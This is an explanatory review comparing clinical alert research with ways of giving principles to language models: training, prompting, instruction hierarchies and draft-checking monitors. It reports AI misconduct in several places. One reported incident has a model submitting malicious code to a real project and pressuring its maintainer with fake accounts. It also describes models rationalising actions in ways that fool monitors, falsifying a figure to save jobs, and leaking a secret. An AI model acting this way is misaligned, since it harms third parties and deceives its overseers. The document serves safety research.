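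The prompted characters were particularly fragile and often reverted to the standard helpful assistant. The trained ones held up best on average. However, a prompted model in this test has to choose between two instructions in its context. It may be reasonable to drop a role when the user asks, but dropping a safety rule on request would be a serious failure.

Training can also affect behaviour that the constitution doesn't mention. Maiya's constitutions described only desired traits, but training also made the models less likely to show the opposite traits. The training hardly affected general knowledge and reasoning, except in a deliberately malicious character whose constitution encouraged misleading answers.

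A sufficiently capable model can also handle unfamiliar cases with a prompt. Minder's team gave 240 of their questions to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model that had never trained on their constitution. It scored 94.2% without the constitution and 98.3% with it in the context, a difference of about ten mistakes. This shows that a strong model may need neither special training nor a prompt to answer most such questions, although the difference in size makes comparison with the 3-billion-parameter models unfair.

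There seems to be no direct comparison of prompting and training on long tasks. Prompted instructions often have less effect as a conversation grows. A trained principle doesn't rely on text that can get lost among later messages, but earlier text can still weaken trained behaviour. Maiya's team let an untrained model write the first answer, then asked a trained one to "tell me more". Models trained only on the larger model's answers often went back to sounding like the ordinary assistant. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.66 to 0.84 at recognising their characters, compared with 0.86 to 0.95 for models that had also trained on their own reflections.

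Later training can weaken a principle as well. Minder's team trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Afterwards, all the models followed the constitution less well, and plain harmful requests succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data prevented most of the damage.

### Using principles at both stages

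Developers can use the same principles in training and at inference time. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 7,034 examples in which doctors corrected a language model's draft criteria for judging medical answers, and condenses these criteria into 119 clinical principles. The principles supply criteria during training for questions that no doctor has reviewed, and they guide the model in revising its own answers at inference time.

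With this framework, a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, scored 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations. Much larger models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, scored lower. The score is for the framework as a whole, so separating the effects of training and revision would require testing the same model with each alone.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, compared training with a different kind of control at inference time. Their agents play text adventures in which deception or killing can help them win. They are not language models with principles in their context. Instead, small classifiers estimate whether each available action is unethical, and the system mixes that judgement with the agent's own preference:

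probability of action = (1 − *α*) × agent's preference + *α* × classifier's preference

When *α* is 0, the agent plays as it was trained to, and when *α* is 1, the classifier alone determines the agent's actions. This method is called test-time policy shaping.

| Agent | Points, as a percentage of the maximum | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to win | 29.7 | 162 |
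| Trained to win, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained to win, then shaped with *α* = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Trained to win, then shaped with *α* = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their method, shaping, leads to fewer violations than training with a penalty. With *α* at 0.5, shaping removed slightly more of the excess violations than training did, but it nearly halved the score. Training removed most of them and lowered the score by two points. An agent that learns the penalty while it learns the game can look for another way to win, whereas correcting it afterwards mostly takes away its best moves.

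Shaping still has a practical advantage, because a developer can change *α* or target another kind of harm without retraining the agent. That flexibility is also a risk, since the agent trained with a penalty became more deceptive and violent when the researchers reversed the classifiers' preferences.

### Training a model to obey its prompt

A developer can also train a model to follow whatever rules it receives. This training stores the tendency to prioritize those rules in the weights, while the rules stay in the prompt, where they are easy to change.

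Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SoFA*, tested existing models on 55 rules, each requiring a particular sentence under certain conditions. To pass on a rule about diet advice, for example, a model had to add the sentence when a user asked about nutrition and leave it out when the question was about something else, such as photosynthesis. Some users also tried to talk the model out of the rule. No model passed more than 40% of the time. GPT-4 resisted these users better than GPT-3.5 but more often applied rules where they didn't belong, much like a clinical message that appears for the wrong patient.

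Lu's team then generated 20,361 rules and paired them with 42,151 user requests. Some requests fell under the rule, others were unrelated to it, and about a fifth encouraged the model to break it. The training also included ordinary answers to the same requests with no rule present, so that the model would learn to depend on the rule instead of memorising the answer. Context distillation has the opposite aim of teaching a model to behave the same way after the text is removed from the prompt.

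Developers now usually treat this as a problem of ranking instructions by their source. In an instruction hierarchy, the model's provider has the highest priority, followed by the developer of an application, the user, and finally text returned by tools such as web searches. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Let *B* be the set of answers that are still acceptable, which at first includes every possible answer. Each source, from highest to lowest, allows a set of answers *C*. The model then updates *B* as follows:

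- if some answers are in both *B* and *C*, keep only those
- if none are, leave *B* unchanged and ignore the lower-ranked instruction

Suppose the system prompt requires the model to suggest a housing adviser, and the tenant asks for a two-sentence answer. The model can follow both instructions, so both apply. If she instead asks it not to mention any advisers, it can't follow both, and the system prompt takes priority.

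Stating this ranking in the prompt is not enough. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which performance fell sharply when instructions conflicted, and describing the hierarchy helped little. A model that doesn't reliably put the system prompt first may not obey an instruction in that prompt to do so.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret. Another model kept writing new messages to try to make it fail, and software checked the answers. Some tasks looked forbidden but were harmless, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

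Training raised the share of answers that respected the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training had concentrated on simple rules that software could check, so in this case it made a written principle far more effective without teaching the principle itself.

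After training, the model won 66% of comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 model on typical chat questions, down from 71%, and a measure of users' preferences also fell. The model did not get better at handling conflicts between the system prompt and the application developer's instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes later benchmarks that also cover conflicts in tool outputs and between instructions in different languages.

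A model that obeys whatever rules it receives will obey harmful ones too, so it needs some principles that the prompt can't remove. Lu's training therefore included rejecting harmful rules, and placed a fixed set of constitutional rules above those supplied for each conversation.

### Comparing the routes

| | Principle trained in | Principle in the prompt | Model trained to obey supplied rules |
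|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts between conversations, but later training can weaken it | Lasts while the text is in the context, often with less effect as the context grows | The habit lasts, but each rule applies only while it is in the context |
| Ease of update | Requires new data and training | Requires an edit | Requires an edit |
| Visibility to an auditor | Behaviour is visible, but the principle in the weights is not | The full text is visible, if the developer shares it | The rules are visible, but only tests reveal how firmly the model obeys |
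| Extra cost per use | None | More tokens to process | More tokens to process |
| Unforeseen cases | Can carry over well, or have side effects | Depends on how the model interprets the text | The model can follow new rules, but may have none for the case |
| If the text is missing | The behaviour continues | The direct effect ends | The model has no rule to obey |

Cost per use matters most for widely used models. Suppose a constitution is 2,000 tokens long and processing it costs $1 per million tokens. Including it adds $0.002 to each answer, so a $20,000 training run that replaced it would pay for itself after ten million answers. It would take more answers if the system reused its earlier processing of the fixed prompt, because the prompt would then cost less.

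Principles are easier to update in a prompt than in a trained model, especially if the model learned them during pretraining. Minder's team spent about 13,000 hours of processor time writing reflections and 6,300 hours pretraining each 3-billion-parameter model. Changing an article of their constitution through pretraining would mean repeating much of that work, whereas changing a prompt takes minutes.

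Training can also change more than the developer intended. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effects on 66 values. The similarity of the values' descriptions was a poor predictor of these effects, with a correlation of only 0.05, while measurements of the models' internal activity reached 0.45. The paper also cites a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer may therefore not foresee what training on a constitution will do, even after reading it carefully.

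An auditor who has only the training data may also be unable to tell which principles lie behind the preferences in it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) had two language models each infer a list of principles from the same human preferences. One list emphasised understanding the user's concerns and relationships, and the other emphasised managing the conversation and giving practical advice. The two lists predicted people's choices almost equally well, with 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy. An auditor who has the prompt at least knows which words the model received, although the model may not have followed them.

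### Education and reminders

The closest medical counterpart to training is education, which shapes what clinicians know and value before they see the patient. *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, a 2021 Cochrane review by Forsetlund and colleagues, found that they raised adherence by about 7 percentage points compared with no intervention. That is similar to the average gain of 5.8 points from on-screen messages in Kwan's review, though the two figures come from different trials with different tasks.

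The benefit of adding education to a message is less clear. Kwan and colleagues found no detectable difference between trials that combined decision support with education and those that didn't. Van de Velde's direct comparisons did find a gain from added support, but they don't separate education from other kinds of support. If clinicians mostly forget things they already mean to do, as McDonald argued, teaching them the guideline again would not solve the main problem.

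McDonald's 1976 trial suggests that clinicians lose most of the improvement in adherence when reminders stop, rather than forming lasting habits. Overall, adherence was twice as high with reminders as without them. The groups swapped during the trial, so the rate without reminders included doctors who had previously received them. If those doctors had kept up their higher rate, the twofold difference would have been possible only if the other group had almost never adhered before it got reminders.

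*Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care 12 Months After Stopping Interventions* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) followed clinicians for a year after researchers switched off several measures against unnecessary antibiotics. One measure was an on-screen message that required a written reason for the prescription. After it stopped, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while in the control group it fell from 14.2% to 11.8%, so most of the difference between the groups disappeared. Among clinicians who had received emails comparing them with their best-performing colleagues, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%. The emails may therefore have changed clinicians' habits more than the message did.

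## Is a language model enough like a clinician for the lessons to carry over?

Much of an on-screen message's effect disappears when the hospital switches it off, and a principle's direct effect ends when a developer deletes it from the prompt. A parallel like this may have the same cause in both settings or be a coincidence. Clinical findings are useful to model developers only where the causes match, so we need to ask why clinicians and models depart from advice.

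### The case for transfer

A doctor who receives advice already has prescribing habits formed over years, just as a model already has tendencies formed in training. Both also have other demands to meet. The doctor may have a patient with four complaints and a full waiting room, while the model may have a user's request, a pasted lease and fifty other instructions.

Language models and doctors can also both know a rule without acting on it. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) studied conflicts between instructions from sources of different rank, and read the reasoning that models wrote before answering. A model could overlook the relevant instruction, notice it but give priority to the wrong one, or decide correctly and then break the rule anyway. A doctor can likewise miss a reminder to order a vaccine, decide that it doesn't apply, or mean to order the vaccine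 and forget.

In one test, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to answer only in English, and the user's last message asked for French. The model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when Kariyappa and Suh asked it to look for a conflicting request or an answer that disobeyed the system prompt, it was almost always right. McDonald's account of doctors' lapses would fit this model well.

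Other studies find models that get partway to compliance. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* examined answers that matched neither of two conflicting tasks. For eight of nine models, the most common failure was to name the right task and then answer incorrectly. Some of those answers were probably failed attempts at the right task. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, to separate dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 98.2%. The model's own answers flagged only 45.1% of the dangerous cases. The paper calls this a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but the two figures measure different things, and a classifier may extract information that the model can't use.

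Language models can also resemble doctors when they receive alerts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), language models reviewed a security system's alerts and decided which ones a human analyst should see. They closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also between a third and a half of the alerts that showed a real attack. The models were not tired, so fatigue cannot explain why they dismissed correct alerts. It may also not explain some of the clinician overrides that researchers attribute to it.

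### The case against

Each alert uses up a doctor's time and patience. A principle adds tokens that the developer pays for and may make the user wait, but neither gives the model a reason to skip it. A model also usually starts a session with no memory of earlier false alarms. Of Ancker's two explanations for ignored messages, overload is therefore more likely to carry over than desensitisation.

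There are exceptions. When a long task outgrows the context, software replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from there. This is called compaction. The summary can preserve an earlier judgement, including a wrong one.

A bigger difference is that a developer can make a model check every draft, whereas no hospital could have doctors compare each prescription with every guideline. Such checks are promising because Bell and colleagues found that models recognise violations better than they avoid them. Kariyappa and Suh tested two kinds of monitor. One runs alongside the model and looks for conflicts in the input. If it finds one, the system discards the answer, inserts a warning and starts again, much like a triggered alert. The other reviews the draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a higher-ranking instruction.

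Across three models, the best monitor cut failures to follow rules by 81% to 99%. For GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attackers who adapted to the defence. By comparison, the typical clinical result, a gain of 5.8 points from a baseline of 39.4%, removes about 10% of omissions. But a monitor that rewrites every draft that breaks a rule is a kind of hard stop, so its mistakes will reach users.

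The effect sizes in clinical studies and the evidence about clinicians' annoyance are therefore poor guides to how language models behave. The evidence about competing demands and unfulfilled intentions is more relevant, provided that models do act against information they already have.

### An attack that the model itself called harmful

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a security exercise. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting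 it. AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona", so it might simply have lacked a fact. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, first replacing misleading words such as "persona" and then adding up to 16 clarifications, for example that the account was older than the exercise and that the model was using the live internet. In separate calls, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

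With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs where it only made preparations.

This experiment mostly tested the effect of putting facts, rather than a principle, in the context. The clarifications identified the maintainer and largely left the model to conclude that it should stop, though at least one of the 16 also specified that the maintainer was out of scope. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the explicit prohibition clearly reduced attacks far more than the facts alone did.

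In two direct comparisons, systems that recommended an action did about as well as systems that didn't, perhaps because doctors can work out for themselves what to do about a high cholesterol result. Language models seem to differ from clinicians in this respect, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model will act on a similar inference, even if it can state the conclusion when asked.

Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, so its conduct elsewhere is harder to predict.

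A language model can act in line with its judgement, but does not always do so. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested small open models on 248 scenarios, presenting each one twice, once with the model as the person who must act and once with it as an observer. In one scenario, a hospital will earn a bonus that saves three jobs if its average emergency wait is under 30 minutes, but the true average is 38. OLMo-3-7B judged that reporting the true figure was right, but when its own job was at stake, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

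OLMo acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the screened scenarios. It could reason before answering as an observer but had to reply with a single letter as the actor, which might partly explain the gap between its judgement and its actions. But it contradicted itself less often in matching scenarios without the pressure, where the formats differed in the same way. Two organisations also post-trained the same Llama-3.1 weights, and only Meta's version showed the gap. A trial on one model may therefore be weak evidence about another, even when they share a base.

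### When a principle conflicts with something else

Training can give a model a habit that a prompt doesn't overcome. The career reflection program that Nepal's team studied hardly ever challenged people, although its prompt told it to. Conflicts between a prompt and a user's instructions are easier to study because researchers can write both. *Prompt Governance* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, reports that models resolve such conflicts with only moderate accuracy and sometimes follow the lower-ranking instruction more reliably.

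*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes an investment agent whose system prompt told it to maximise profit, and whose user then told it to minimise carbon emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the user's goal without extended reasoning, but when it used extended reasoning, it explained that it had to keep to the original goal. These are only two transcripts, not a measured rate, but Reblitz-Richardson also found that reasoning about the stakes before acting brought models' actions closer to their judgement.

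That kind of reasoning doesn't protect against a bad rule. In some of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, obeying a written approval requirement would harm somebody who wasn't present. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and another model, GPT-OSS-20B, towards following the rule. A doctor in that position ought to override the rule, so a study that measured only adherence would score the worse decision higher.

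The cause of failure also varies between models. In Kariyappa and Suh's tests of formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B mostly prioritized the wrong instruction when the two were close together, but increasingly overlooked the right one as more text separated them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed safety tasks by reasoning correctly and then breaking the rule. In one example, a model noted in its reasoning that a secret code must not appear in the answer, then included the code anyway. Repeating the rule might help a model that had overlooked it, but this model needed someone or something to check its draft.

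### What a stated reason is worth

A developer could require a model to explain each departure from a principle, as some hospitals require clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert. The stock reasons clinicians give often reveal little. Models write longer explanations, but these can be misleading.

Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file. Models took this to show that the maintainer was a planted AI agent, but human programmers who use coding agents have such files too. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Because honest mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion, the researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish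 its task.

Mythos 5 attacked just as often when some of the 16 clarifications removed details it had cited as evidence, which suggests that its decision didn't depend on those details. The model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, although another model judged that in 18 of 25 runs the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real. Reasons like these can also mislead a monitor. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed the same model's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

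A model's stated reasons can still be useful even when it does what it should. In 100 further simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. When it didn't, it mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Runs of both kinds would count as compliance in a simple tally, but Mythos 5 might attack once the obstacle is gone.

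The best way to test a reason given for a decision is to change the fact it relies on and see whether the decision changes. Doctors' responses to the painkiller alerts provided similar evidence, because they depended heavily on whether the patient had taken such a drug before.

### An experiment that would test the lessons

A direct test would need a set of principles and several hundred realistic cases. For each case, experts would decide in advance which principles apply and whether anything justifies an exception. Each model would then answer every case under six conditions:

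| Condition | What the model receives | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No principles | The request alone | Gives baseline adherence |
| Full set | The request and every principle | With irrelevant text, to show the effect of the principles' content |
| Retrieved | Principles chosen by a search program | With the oracle, to show the cost of search errors |
| Oracle | Only the principles that apply | With the full set, to show whether extra principles weaken the relevant ones |
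| Irrelevant text | Unrelated text as long as the full set | With no principles, to show the effect of length |
| Check after the draft | The full set, then a review and possible revision | With the full set, to show what checking adds |

The oracle condition has a shorter context as well as fewer principles. A useful seventh condition would pad the oracle's principles with irrelevant text to the length of the full set. If the padded version still did better than the full set, the likely cause would be competition between principles rather than length.

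If the clinical lessons carry over, a model should do better with the oracle than with the full set, gains should be larger where baseline adherence is low, and adherence should improve more than results do. If a model did equally well with the oracle and the full set, that would be evidence that the lesson about overload does not carry over, at least for that model and that number of principles.

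Measuring adherence alone would not be enough. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that a prompt can push a model towards one kind of response in general without making it much better at telling cases apart. Judges who don't know the experimental condition should therefore classify each departure from a principle as justified or unjustified, and count the cases in which a model followed a principle that didn't apply. To measure results, the test should include some agent tasks whose outcomes software can verify, such as whether a customer received the refund that was due.

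Reblitz-Richardson's design offers two useful additions: a matching version of each case without the pressure, and a positive control, which is an instruction to take the wrong action. The control shows whether the test can detect a change in behaviour. Without it, a finding of no effect could just mean that the test is insensitive.

The number of cases depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two separate groups with adherence *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each is approximately

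*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Kwan's typical baseline of 39.4% and average gain of 5.8 points give *p*₁ = 0.394 and *p*₂ = 0.452. The calculation is then 7.84 × 0.486 ÷ 0.00336, or about 1,130 cases per arm, which makes about 6,800 answers across six arms. Making five comparisons at a stricter 1% threshold would raise the requirement to about 1,690 cases per arm.

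Testing a principle that models already usually follow takes an even larger sample. If baseline adherence is 90% and the odds ratio is again 1.43, adherence rises only to 92.8%, and detecting that increase takes about 1,570 cases per arm at the ordinary threshold.

Unlike a clinician, a model can answer the same case in every condition without remembering the previous attempt, so developers can compare its answers case by case. If adherence differed between two conditions in 20% of cases, with more gains than losses, this comparison would need only about 460 cases to detect the 5.8-point gain. The test would still have to be repeated on several models.

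### Running a rule silently

Before showing clinicians a new alert, some hospitals run its rule in the background and record when the alert would have appeared. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* describes a four-week background run of three alerts about palliative care in emergency departments. The alerts would have appeared 844 times in about 9,000 visits. *Development and initial implementation of electronic clinical decision supports* describes a 30-day background run of kidney injury alerts on 14 hospital units in Calgary, and counts the alerts by severity, location and the drugs involved.

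A silent run can also help designers adjust a rule. *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)* describes two one-month runs of an alert about opioids and sedatives. The first tested the programming, and the second checked that the risk criteria were selecting the right prescriptions. The length of these runs varies widely. According to *An Implementation Science Framework to Develop a Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Mayo Clinic silently ran alerts about an inherited form of high cholesterol for three months. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* reports automated tests followed by about 24 hours of silent observation. Users reported no misfiring alerts after that release, but one day could easily miss a fault that affects one patient a month.

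Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found no clear guidelines for silent trials of medical AI and huge variation in their methods and measures.

A developer could run retrieval silently by recording which principles the search would have added to real conversations, without adding them. People would then check a sample for irrelevant principles. They would also need to check conversations where the search returned nothing useful, since it may have missed a principle there. An audit of only the 844 alerts in the emergency departments could have found false alarms, but not any patients the rules had missed in the other 8,000 or so visits.

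A hospital that runs an alert silently can't see what the doctor would have done after reading it, but a developer can have a model write a second answer with the principle in its context and compare it with the one the user received. This would show changes in the answer, though not how the user would have responded. For an agent, the software would have to simulate the second version's actions, and a model may not behave the same way in a simulation. In 89% of runs in AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so its behaviour there may not match its behaviour in real use.

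A silent run is only the first stage of a careful release. The checklist by Van de Velde and colleagues calls for introducing decision support in steps, monitoring its use and results, and fixing malfunctions quickly. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) gives similar advice for AI agents in laboratories, recommending a silent period and then a pilot in which people approve the agent's actions. It also recommends that laboratories consider revalidating the system after any change to a prompt or knowledge source. By that standard, even rewording a principle, which takes a developer minutes, may call for another round of tests.
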